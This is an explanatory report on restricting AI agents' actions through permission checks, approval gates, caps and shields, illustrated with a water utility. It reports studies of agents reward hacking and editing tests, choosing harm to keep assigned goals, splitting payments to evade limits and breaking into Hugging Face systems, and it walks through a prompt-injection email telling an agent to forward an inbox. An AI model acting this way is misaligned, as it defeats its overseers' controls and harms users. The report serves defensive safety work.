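# Restricting an AI system's action space as a safety and regulatory measure

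## What is an AI system's action space?

An AI system's action space is the set of actions it can take in its deployment. A customer-service chatbot can do little more than send text. A coding assistant can also open files and run programs, and a controller in a power station can move machinery. Restricting the action space means removing actions from that set or attaching conditions to them, which reduces the damage that a mistake or a hostile instruction can cause. Companies already do this with human staff when they let a new clerk look up an account but not close it, and legislators do something similar when they reserve a decision for a licensed professional. The approach limits what the model's output can cause without changing the model itself, so engineers and regulators can apply it to systems whose inner workings they do not understand.

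### From reinforcement learning to tool calls

The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step, the program is in a state s and picks an action a from a set A, the action space. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the program receives a reward. An example in *Spaces*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, has only three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. In chess, the available actions are the legal moves, which change with the position.

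A policy, written π(a | s), assigns a probability to each action a in A when the system is in state s. Training adjusts π and can make a bad action rare, but it doesn't guarantee that the action will never occur in a state the training missed. Deleting the action from A sets its probability to zero under any policy, which is much of the appeal of restriction as a safety measure.

A language model without tools can only produce text, so its action space is the set of all possible strings. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this as the older way of training such models, in which the model receives a prompt, emits one response, and the episode ends. Once developers connect tools, the action space becomes A = T ∪ C, where T is the set of texts and C is the set of tool calls. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments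 Fully Simulated* (2026) uses the same split, and *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) defines a tool call as a pair (f, args), where f comes from a list of tools that the developers fix in advance and args can be any values that the tool accepts.

The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to the size of A. A tool that opens or closes any one of twelve valves adds 24 actions, while one that runs any command the model types adds more than anyone could list. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a framework for governing AI agents, gives the example of GitHub's connector for AI systems, a single tool that lets an agent both commit code and read proposed changes.

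The model itself only produces a string, and ordinary software around it parses the string, recognises an action and executes it, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes. Depending on that software, the output may become an answer on a screen, a function call or a command to a motor. An agent is a system that repeats this process, using tools over several steps to pursue a goal.

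Researchers do not quite agree on how to classify text output. Zhang and colleagues treat it as output that leaves the external state unchanged, while *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* lists talking to a human as an external action, alongside steering a robot. The difference hardly matters when training a model to use a search engine, but it matters for safety because the people who read the text are part of the world and may act on it. This report therefore counts text as an action. A system that only produces messages for people to read is a communication-only system, and its action space is small but not empty.

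### Capability, affordance and permission

Whether an action belongs to A depends on the model and on what surrounds it. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, separated the two. They work mostly at Apollo Research, an organisation in London that studies the risks of advanced AI, and they distinguish three senses of "capability":

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any set of resources.
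- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the resources it has. A model may know how to browse the web, but without an internet connection it cannot do so.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present resources to get hold of others. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could open a calculator on a website.

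From here on, "capability" means absolute capability, which is what a model could do if it had every suitable tool and resource. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system, such as an email account. Adding affordances expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities.

A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a stated way, such as reading email but not sending it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a later Apollo Research report on loss of control over AI, show that a system can have an affordance without the matching permission, or the permission without the affordance. A system may have access to a social media site, and so be able to read posts, but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site. An action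 is open to the system only if the model is capable of it, the affordance is available, and the permission covers it.

An instruction alone does not remove an action from A. If a developer writes "do not send email" in the model's instructions but leaves the email account fully connected, sending email is still in A because the system can still do it. To remove it, the developer needs a permission check, which is software outside the model that compares each proposed action with the permitted ones before carrying it out.

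Affordances and permissions are more practical to regulate than capabilities because a developer can usually read them off a configuration file. Capabilities need testing, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that watching a system's behaviour can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. Stix and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would allow a loss of control, or at what level. But an inventory of affordances is reliable only on the day someone makes it, because a system with a browser can reach services that nobody listed, and some agents write new skills for themselves in code. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* rates writing such skills as significantly riskier than storing new facts or experiences.

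Terminology also varies between documents, so readers have to check which sense each one uses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, for example, calls an agent's components and design its "affordances", and calls running code and altering an agent's permissions "capabilities".

### Autonomy is a separate matter

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. It varies independently of the range of actions the system can take, though the two are easy to confuse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that philosophers have sometimes linked them.

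The size of an AI system's action space is distinct from its autonomy. For example, a program in a company's accounts department might sort invoices overnight with nobody watching. It has almost complete autonomy but a tiny action space, because it can only mark each invoice as normal or suspect. An agent in the same office might have a large action space that includes writing emails, editing the ledger, running code and paying suppliers. It has almost no autonomy if every step must wait for a clerk to accept it, which is called an approval gate.

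Real systems show the same pattern, though less neatly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0, where the system depends entirely on the person in charge, to A.5, where it needs no oversight. They grade both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. AlphaGo could only play the board game Go in a simulated game, whereas Claude could control a browser and call outside software. By contrast, Sharkey and colleagues describe an agent that can take a wide range of actions but has to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code.

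A broad permission can weaken limits on an AI system's autonomy. If a person approves "run any code on this machine" once, the system can then take many actions that the person never sees, a risk that Stix and colleagues raise. Requiring approval limits autonomy only if each approval covers something narrow enough for a person to judge.

### Bengio's four factors

On 25 July 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) named four factors that governments could influence to make a catastrophe less likely. The first is access, which covers who may use powerful systems, how many people may do so, and under what rules. The second is misalignment, the gap between what a system does and what its operators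 intended. The third is raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data. The fourth is the "scope of actions", meaning the system's ability to influence people, affect the world and cause harm.

To illustrate scope, Bengio compared an AI system that controls powerful weapons with one that controls only a building's heating and air conditioning. The weapons system can do far more damage because each of its actions can have more serious consequences. This is true even if it is no more intelligent than the building system and has fewer actions available, such as a single launch button compared with hundreds of thermostats.

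Bengio's scope is somewhat wider than A. It includes harm caused indirectly through other people's actions, and it takes account of society's ability to prevent or limit the harm, so the same action can count for less in a well-defended world. Bengio also saw how quickly scope can change. He cited AutoGPT, a program that used the intellectual power of an existing question-answering model to act on the internet with no person in the loop. He proposed, among other measures, limiting the ability of highly capable systems to act in the world.

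### Five levels

The table sets out five levels for classifying systems, since "much hangs on it" is too vague a criterion. The report uses these levels as a common scale for the laws, failures and experiments discussed later.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Communicate only | Send messages that people read | Answer a question |
| 2. Read outside data | Fetch information from files, sensors, databases or the web | Look up a customer's record |
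| 3. Make reversible digital changes | Alter records or settings that staff can restore | Edit a document that keeps old versions |
| 4. Make irreversible digital changes | Alter things that staff cannot restore, payments included | Transfer money |
| 5. Control physical or critical systems | Move machinery, or run systems on which safety or essential services depend | Open a valve |

The ordering is a convention adopted for this report and doesn't come from any law or technical standard. A system's level is that of the highest action it can take, and in most deployments it can take lower-level actions too. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. Deleting a file is a level 3 action if a backup exists and a level 4 action if none does, so the level depends on the deployment as much as on the tool. Reading can also send information out, since a web request contains text. The levels rank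 the means available to a system, not the harm it could cause, so a message that talks someone into a terrible decision is still level 1.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their comparable scale efficacy. It combines how strongly a system can affect its environment with the kind of environment it is in: simulated, mediated (where the system affects the outside world only through people) or physical. A system that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. One with constrained impact scores E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment scores E.5. The stand-alone chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 scores E.2, above AlphaGo's E.1, because its answers can influence what people think and decide.

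Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale captures magnitude, which the five levels do not. Both of Bengio's systems, the weapons and the heating, are at level 5 in the table, but on the efficacy scale a modest heating controller would probably rate near E.3 and the weapons higher. The five levels handle digital actions better. A bank transfer ordered by software is not simulated, needs no human intermediary and moves no object, so it fits none of the three environments well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel encounter this difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they describe as working mainly in a mediated environment but able to shape the world more directly through software calls. They mention that a refined version of their matrix could add reversibility. The five levels use it to separate level 3 from level 4, because many of the rules and accidents involving software agents concern whether anyone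 could undo what the agent did.

### One model at a water utility

The running example is an imaginary water utility that supplies a mid-sized town from a treatment plant and several reservoirs. It has licensed one general-purpose language model, whose weights stay the same throughout the example. Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's NIS-2 directive on cybersecurity counts drinking water among its sectors of high criticality. But not every use of AI in a critical sector is critical. Stix and colleagues compare a military system that transcribes archive documents with another that helps select targets.

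Suppose the chlorine reading at one reservoir falls below its normal range at two in the morning. Chlorine keeps the water free of germs on its way to the taps, but too little or far too much is dangerous.

At level 1 the duty engineer types the reading into a chat window and asks what to do. The model suggests likely causes and a new dose. It has only the information the engineer has given it, and nothing happens unless the engineer acts.

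At level 2 the model can query the sensors, the laboratory results and the maintenance records. It finds that a technician replaced the sensor last week and that the neighbouring readings look normal, and it reports that the sensor may be at fault. The engineer still does everything else.

With level 3 actions, the model can open a repair ticket, move a technician's visit forward in the scheduling software and mark the sensor as unreliable in the database. If these changes are mistaken, staff can restore the old schedule and database entry in the morning.

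Level 4 adds actions that staff cannot undo on their own. The model can order chlorine and pay the supplier, or delete readings it takes to be false. The supplier may agree to a refund, but staff cannot recover the deleted readings.

At level 5 the model is connected to the plant's control system. It can change the rate of the dosing pumps, open valves and shut off a reservoir, and the water that leaves the plant while those changes are in effect goes to people's homes. The utility could still require the duty engineer to approve each change before it takes effect. That would reduce the system's autonomy, but the system would stay at level 5.

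## How does the range of actions change the harm a system can do?

The same misreading of a chlorine sensor can do far more harm when a model runs the dosing pumps than when it answers the duty engineer in a chat window. The mistake can be trivial or deadly, take effect in seconds or over weeks, affect one person or a whole town, and be fully reversible or permanent. Much also depends on whether someone can catch it first. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses the term "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between.

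*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) gives an example involving AutoGPT, the program that Bengio had cited in the Senate. Someone asks the agent to free up disk space by cleaning logs. The agent plans several steps and then runs a command that deletes the machine's log directory, which destabilises the machine. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to do anything harmful. If a chatbot had suggested the same command, an administrator could have read it before running it.

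### From level 1 to level 5

The table compares the five levels at the water utility, assuming that no approval gate holds an action back.

| Level | Person between output and effect | Speed | Undoing the effect | People affected | A bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Communicate only | Always | As fast as the reader acts | Easy until someone acts on the message | Anyone the reader's decision affects | The engineer follows bad advice on the dose |
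| 2. Read outside data | For any change, but not for the query | Seconds | Staff cannot call back data that has left | Everyone in the records | A web search carries customers' details out |
| 3. Reversible digital changes | None | Seconds | Staff restore the old version | People who rely on the records | A technician drives to the wrong reservoir |
| 4. Irreversible digital changes | None | Seconds | Staff cannot do it alone | People whose money or data is at stake | The only copy of the sensor history disappears |
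| 5. Physical or critical systems | None | As fast as the equipment | Staff can reset the pump but not recall the water | Everyone the plant supplies | Overdosed water reaches homes |

Even at level 3, undoing a change depends on someone noticing in time. Staff can restore the schedule in the morning, but by then the technician has made the trip. Stix and colleagues account for this when they sort 12 scenarios for loss of control over AI. They rate each scenario for severity and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

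The number of people affected doesn't always rise with the level. A chatbot that gives a million readers the same bad medical advice could hurt more people than a faulty pump in one town, but only if the readers act on it.

### The worst case

Let H(π) be the expected harm in a deployment if the system follows policy π, and let W(A) be the greatest expected harm that any policy could cause using actions in A:

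W(A) = max H(π), over all policies π that use only actions in A.

If A′ is a subset of A, then W(A′) ≤ W(A). Every policy that uses only actions in A′ is also a policy on A, so the maximum over A covers all of those policies and can't be lower than W(A′).

It can come out the same, though. Suppose the worst use of the utility's pump controls scores 100 on some scale of harm, the worst use of its payment tool scores 10, and the worst use of its repair tickets scores 1. Taking away the pump controls brings W down from 100 to 10. Taking away the tickets leaves it at 100, because the worst policy never needed them. (The scores treat each tool separately. Several harmless-looking actions can also combine into a harmful sequence, so a real estimate of W has to consider whole policies.)

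The same proof applies to benefit. If B(A) is the greatest expected benefit that any policy could achieve with A, then B(A′) ≤ B(A). A restriction can therefore reduce the achievable benefit. Without pump control, the model cannot correct a chlorine level that falls overnight, and the town has to wait until the engineer wakes up. A program that only labels invoices, however, loses nothing if it has no email account. The best restrictions remove actions that the most harmful policies need and the most beneficial ones don't. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs.

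The inequality compares a set of actions only with its own subsets. It cannot rank Bengio's weapons controller against his heating controller, because neither set of actions contains the other. It also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the utility caps the dose and then sends the night engineer home because the system now seems safe, the same policy can do more harm than before.

### When a safe action is missing

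W measures the worst harm that any policy could do, but a real system follows one policy and may choose differently when its options change. For example, the utility's model might ask the engineer in nine out of ten unclear cases and raise the dose in the tenth. If the utility removes the "ask the operator" action to save the engineer's time, the model may raise the dose in all ten. The actual harm could then increase tenfold, but W would stay the same because a policy of always raising the dose was already available.

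When a permission check blocks a command, the pump keeps running at its old rate, which is the wrong response if chlorine is already falling. Control engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that address it with a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the software has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 if it hasn't. The function passes an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action of its own. A system that starts in such a state can then remain safe until the end of the run.

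This guarantee requires a model of the system's surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety. A utility might have such a model for a dosing pump, but nobody has one for the open web. The function also rejects some actions that would have been safe, which makes the system somewhat less useful.

For language-model agents, the evidence comes from experiments that add a safe action instead of restricting actions. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit in 144 simulated tasks involving, for example, bank accounts, door locks and health records. The option alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. With instructions on when to quit, the increase was 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Under these instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 and it quit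 72% of its tasks, whereas Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Another language model simulated the tools and scored the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested the "ask" action more directly. She gave eight models programming problems with defective automatic checkers, which encourage reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure without doing the task. With no way to report the defect, the models hacked in 23.6% of runs. A reporting tool alone lowered the rate to 15.0%, and adding a written policy against hacking lowered it to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in the number of problems solved. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with the tool alone than without it. In her earlier work on a blackmail scenario, a reporting channel cut the rate of harmful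 actions from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) similarly let coding agents end a task by flagging it for a person. This option cut GPT-5's rate of cheating from 54% to 9% but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. A safe action helps only if the model takes it, and models differ widely in whether they do.

The lack of such an option has already contributed to damage. In 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gomez recounts that some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and that the agents looked for workarounds when they could have reported the defects. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

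### Two hundred doses a day

Suppose the utility's model sends the pumps 200 dosing commands a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. The expected number of errors is 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. That sounds low, but it adds up to about seven errors a year.

Now the utility adds a hard cap of 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, twice the usual dose. One night the model misplaces a decimal point and orders 10 milligrams per litre instead of 1. Without the cap the pumps would deliver all 10, but with it they deliver 2. The cap limits how large a dose an error can cause, but it doesn't change how often the model makes errors, so the chance of one that day is still 2%.

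An approval gate makes harm less likely. If an engineer reviews every command and catches nine errors in ten, the chance that a wrong dose reaches the pumps falls to about 0.2% a day, but any error she misses is as large as before. She would also have to review a command roughly every seven minutes, day and night, and it's doubtful that anyone could keep catching nine errors in ten at that pace.

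The cap doesn't prevent doses that are too low, such as 0.1, so the utility also needs a floor. The cap also stops the model from giving a dose of 3, which might be the right dose in an emergency. Finally, the errors may not be independent. A broken sensor could cause errors all day, so the same number of errors over the year could come in a few bursts, with the dose at the cap for hours.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, similarly found that software in a simulated bank stopped forbidden transfers without making attempts rare. They told two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, never to transfer more than 1,000 dollars at once and never to split a payment to get round the limit. In tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when the software was there to block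 them. In an example from a version without blocks, a model split a 2,000-dollar payment into two of 1,000. A cap on single transfers would have allowed both.

Yu and colleagues also ran the models without any tools and report that the violation rate rose from zero to as much as 85% once tools were available. Part of that rise follows from the experiment's design, since a model with no transfer tool cannot make a transfer. The 85% is better read as how often a model took a forbidden action when one was available.

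### Finer actions under a flawed target

An action space can also grow without a new tool, if the system gains more precise control over an existing one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test of how this affects a system with a flawed goal. They used reinforcement learning to train programs in four simulated settings: traffic control, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each program learned from one of nine proxy rewards, which were measurable stand-ins for what the designers cared about, and the researchers scored the true objective separately.

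They varied the fineness of the actions only in the traffic setting, where the program controls the acceleration of some of the cars. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step ε and kept the model size fixed. As smaller steps gave the program finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so someone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the decline.

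Rounding to a coarser grid counts as a restriction under the inequality when the finer grid contains every point of the coarser one, as the multiples of ε contain the multiples of 2ε. The inequality implies only that a finer grid cannot lower the worst-case harm. Pan and colleagues found that the program's actual behavior also got worse with a finer grid. But they tested this in one simulated setting with one size of model, as a check on a larger study of model size.

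No published study appears to have repeated the test on language-model agents by giving them a flawed target and varying how fine-grained their actions are. The nearest work changes which actions an agent can take. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also hurt performance on the ordinary version of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. It did not block GPT-5's other methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

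In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the same choice but varied how it had to respond. The model could either do something harmful to preserve a goal it had been given or refuse and lose the goal. It chose harm more often when it had to answer with a tool call than when it answered in free text. The rate of harmful choices fell when the model first had to discover the relevant facts for itself, mostly because many runs never reached a decision. The study covers a single model, but it suggests that giving a model tools can change what it chooses to do as well as what it is able to do.

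### Does restriction make alignment unnecessary?

For some systems, a smaller action space limits the worst possible harm so much that alignment, the work of getting a system to do what its operators intend, hardly matters. A program that can only label invoices can do no worse than label them all wrongly, which a company can tolerate.

Bengio treated his four factors as conditions for major harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise holds that dangerous agency requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together. If a system needs all three to be dangerous, removing its affordances completely would be enough to prevent the danger.

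A system with no way to affect the world is useless, so operators reduce the actions available to it but stop well short of removing them all. The system's goals and intelligence determine how it uses the actions that remain. The same paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate the probability that an answer is true. Even with such a narrow output, the proposal includes training designed to keep the system from developing goals.

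A system can still do harm with the actions a restriction leaves it. In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues kept the action space fixed and made the models larger, and the true reward fell on five of the nine proxies. In one traffic task, small models let cars merge onto a highway. Larger models stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed on the road but left the passengers stuck. Most engineers would put stopping on a list of safe actions. In the COVID setting, the program could only tighten the rules, relax them or keep them, and the larger model still found a policy that scored well on health and the economy but did political harm that its reward ignored.

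The utility could have the same problem with its dose limited to between 0.5 and 2. If it rewards the model for saving chlorine, the model may learn to keep the dose at 0.5 whenever the sensor readings allow it. Every command would pass the permission check, but the town would have less protection than the engineers intended. Narrowing the range further would help, but if the range became too narrow, the model could not respond to a real change in the water.

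Aligned systems also need restrictions. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, systems would occasionally malfunction, because nobody can rule out every fault in advance. A perfectly aligned controller can still misplace a decimal point, and the cap would stop the resulting excessive dose just as it would stop a deliberate one.

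## How are an AI system's actions restricted?

The cap on the chlorine dose applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for both people and programs in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of their other principles matter just as much for AI agents. Complete mediation means that software checks every access, since a single unchecked route would let an agent bypass the checks on the others. Fail-safe defaults mean that software refuses anything not expressly permitted, so if someone forgets to write a rule, the software blocks a legitimate action rather than allowing a breach.

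An ordinary program makes only the requests its programmers wrote into it. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on emails and web pages that strangers wrote. Engineers can list the actions it is allowed to take, even though nobody can list in advance what it will attempt.

### One command through a permission check

At the water utility, the model asks for a change by writing a line that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a new dose of 10 for the North reservoir. Nothing has reached the pumps yet. The permission check compares four things with a policy that the engineers have written: the tool, its arguments, the target, and running totals of what the system has already done. It then allows the action, narrows it, refuses it or sends it to an approval gate. A short policy might look like this:

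| Tool | Runs at once if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor | Always | |
| Set the dose | The reservoir is North or East, and the dose is between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre | Other reservoir: refuse. Dose outside the range: use the nearest limit and alert the engineer |
| Order chlorine | The supplier is on the approved list, and the month's orders stay within $5,000 | Other supplier: refuse. Total too high: ask the engineer |
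| Any other tool | Never | Refuse |

Suppose the model misplaces a decimal point again and submits a dose of 10 for North. The policy allows both the tool and the reservoir, but the dose is out of range, so the check lowers it to 2 and alerts the engineer.

Later the model orders $900 of chlorine from an approved supplier. This would raise the month's total from $4,600 to $5,500, so the order waits until the engineer accepts it. A limit on each order would have allowed it, just as the transfer cap in the simulated bank would have allowed a payment split in two.

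The policy's writer has to decide for each tool whether to narrow a request that exceeds the limit or refuse it. Refusing would have been better in the case of the misplaced decimal point, because the pumps would have stayed at their old dose, which was about right. If chlorine is falling fast and the model submits a dose of 2.5, narrowing it to 2 is better than doing nothing. Narrowing the order makes little sense, because the $400 left in the budget might not pay for a delivery.

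### Approval gates

An approval gate works only if the action that runs is the one that was approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) shows how to guarantee this, using the example of an agent that emails an invoice to an approver. The agent proposes the email. Software outside the model adds who is asking and in which session, writes all the details in a fixed order, and uses a secret key to compute a short code from them. The approval comes from a set of rules, may also need a person's confirmation, and applies only to that code.

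Only a separate program, the executor, can send email. Before sending an email, it computes the code again. If the recipient has changed since the approval, the codes differ and the executor does not send the email. It also rejects approvals that are too old or already used. The design fails if an attacker takes over the executor or if the agent has another way to send email.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended requiring human approval for decisions that are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as making a large, irreversible payment. They pointed out that the person approving needs enough context to understand the decision, and that someone with many approvals to get through has little time for each. They advised banning some actions completely, and suggested that it may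 be prudent to keep agents from controlling weapons.

Shavit and colleagues expected hard-coded limits to become less effective as agents improved. For example, an agent that is blocked from taking an action but allowed to send email could persuade a person to take the action instead. They proposed letting agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels.

### Restrictions that need no approval

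Each approval takes an engineer's time, so most restrictions don't require approval. The simplest is not to give the model a tool at all. Read-only access keeps the tool but removes the functions that change anything, so the model could query the maintenance records but not edit them.

An allow-list names the functions, recipients or suppliers that the system may use. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample configuration for a code-review agent, with a field called "action_space". The file connects the agent to GitHub but lists only two functions, one that fetches a proposed change and one that posts a comment. The agent therefore cannot commit code, even if the connector offers that function.

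Amount limits restrict the size of a single action, and rate limits restrict how quickly small actions add up. The utility might allow three dose changes an hour, which would give the engineer time to notice a faulty sensor. Cao and colleagues' sample agent has to stop after ten steps.

A sandbox, or isolated test environment, lets the system act freely on a copy of the real environment. The utility's model could test a new dosing schedule on a simulated plant, and the engineer could then decide whether to use the schedule in the real plant. Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents.

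Credentials, the passwords and keys that tools need, can expire. A model whose access to a payment system expires after one hour cannot use it to spend money by mistake the next day. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permission ledger that records the objects, purposes and actions a user has authorised, and when the authorisation ends. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, can change the ledger. The model's prediction that the user would agree does not count as permission.

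Delays and undo functions allow mistakes to be corrected after the decision. If the utility holds each payment for an hour, the engineer can still cancel it, so the payment is a level 3 action during that hour and a level 4 action afterwards. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists rollback among its safeguards for agents. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Neither delays nor undo functions help once data has leaked.

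Data is difficult to protect because the model can repeat anything it has read in any message it writes. SecureClaw therefore keeps the full invoice in separate storage and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. In Ma and Schmid's test of 496 cases, sensitive data leaked in 94% of cases without a defence and in 3% with SecureClaw. Another defence, Faramesh, lowered the rate of successful attacks in two other tests but left the leak rate at 94%.

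### Controllers that learn by trial and reward

A dosing pump takes numerical commands, so its limits can be more precise than a fixed cap. The safe range can change with the state of the water, and engineers can sometimes prove that the system will never leave it. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues sorts methods for keeping a system within its safe range by how they handle unsafe actions. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the program chooses. Action replacement substitutes a safe action if the program chooses an unsafe one. Action projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the unsafe choice.

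Take a controller that decides each hour how much chlorine to add to a reservoir. The concentration must stay between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre, and it is now 1.4. The controller can raise it by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and between 0.1 and 0.3 breaks down every hour. If the controller adds a, the highest possible concentration an hour later is

1.4 + a − 0.1,

which stays within the limit of 2 only if a is at most 0.7. Adding 0.8 or 1.0 is therefore unsafe. The lower limit is not a concern this hour, since adding nothing would still leave at least 1.1.

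Suppose the controller's policy gives the six options probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

- Masking sets the last two to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.6. The four safe options now have probabilities of about 0.08, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.33.
- With replacement, the program may still pick 0.8, but the software adds a preset 0.2, which roughly offsets an hour's loss.
- With projection, 0.8 becomes 0.6, the nearest safe option.

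Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Replacement performed best, although it is comparatively simple to build.

Someone still has to work out which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes a way to automate this. Engineers write the safety rule in a formal language and supply a simplified model of the AI system's surroundings. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move, and it keeps only the actions that leave the system able to obey the rule indefinitely. The resulting "shield" can either give the system a list of safe actions or correct its unsafe choices.

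In the reservoir, every concentration between 0.5 and 2 has at least one safe action. At 0.5, adding 0.4 gives between 0.6 and 0.8 an hour later. The controller can therefore stay within the limits as long as the model of the reservoir is right. But if the sensor reads 1.4 when the true value is 1.7, adding 0.6 could raise the concentration to 2.2, even though the software verified the action. The proof also holds only if the pumps deliver the right amount and at least 0.1 breaks down each hour.

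Cao and colleagues propose using projection for language-model agents too. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for doses but not for emails, because an email to the wrong person has no obvious nearest safe alternative.

### Progent

Research on restricting language-model agents mostly concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. Rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent then receives an error message with instructions to try something else and continue with the user's task.

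Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Hidden instructions could influence these revisions, so Progent compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that P allows. The change takes effect automatically if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), but needs approval if P′ would allow any additional call. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, makes the comparison, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgment. An automatic change cannot raise the worst-case harm W, because it leaves the system with a subset of its earlier actions.

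In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. The agent needs three more tools for this, and adding them to the policy requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. When the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

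Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 70 tools in settings such as office work and Slack, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks as without Progent.

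In these main tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The approval requirement therefore did not contribute to the 1.0% result, which came from the quality of the rules GPT-4o wrote. The first policy, without updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and successful attacks fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

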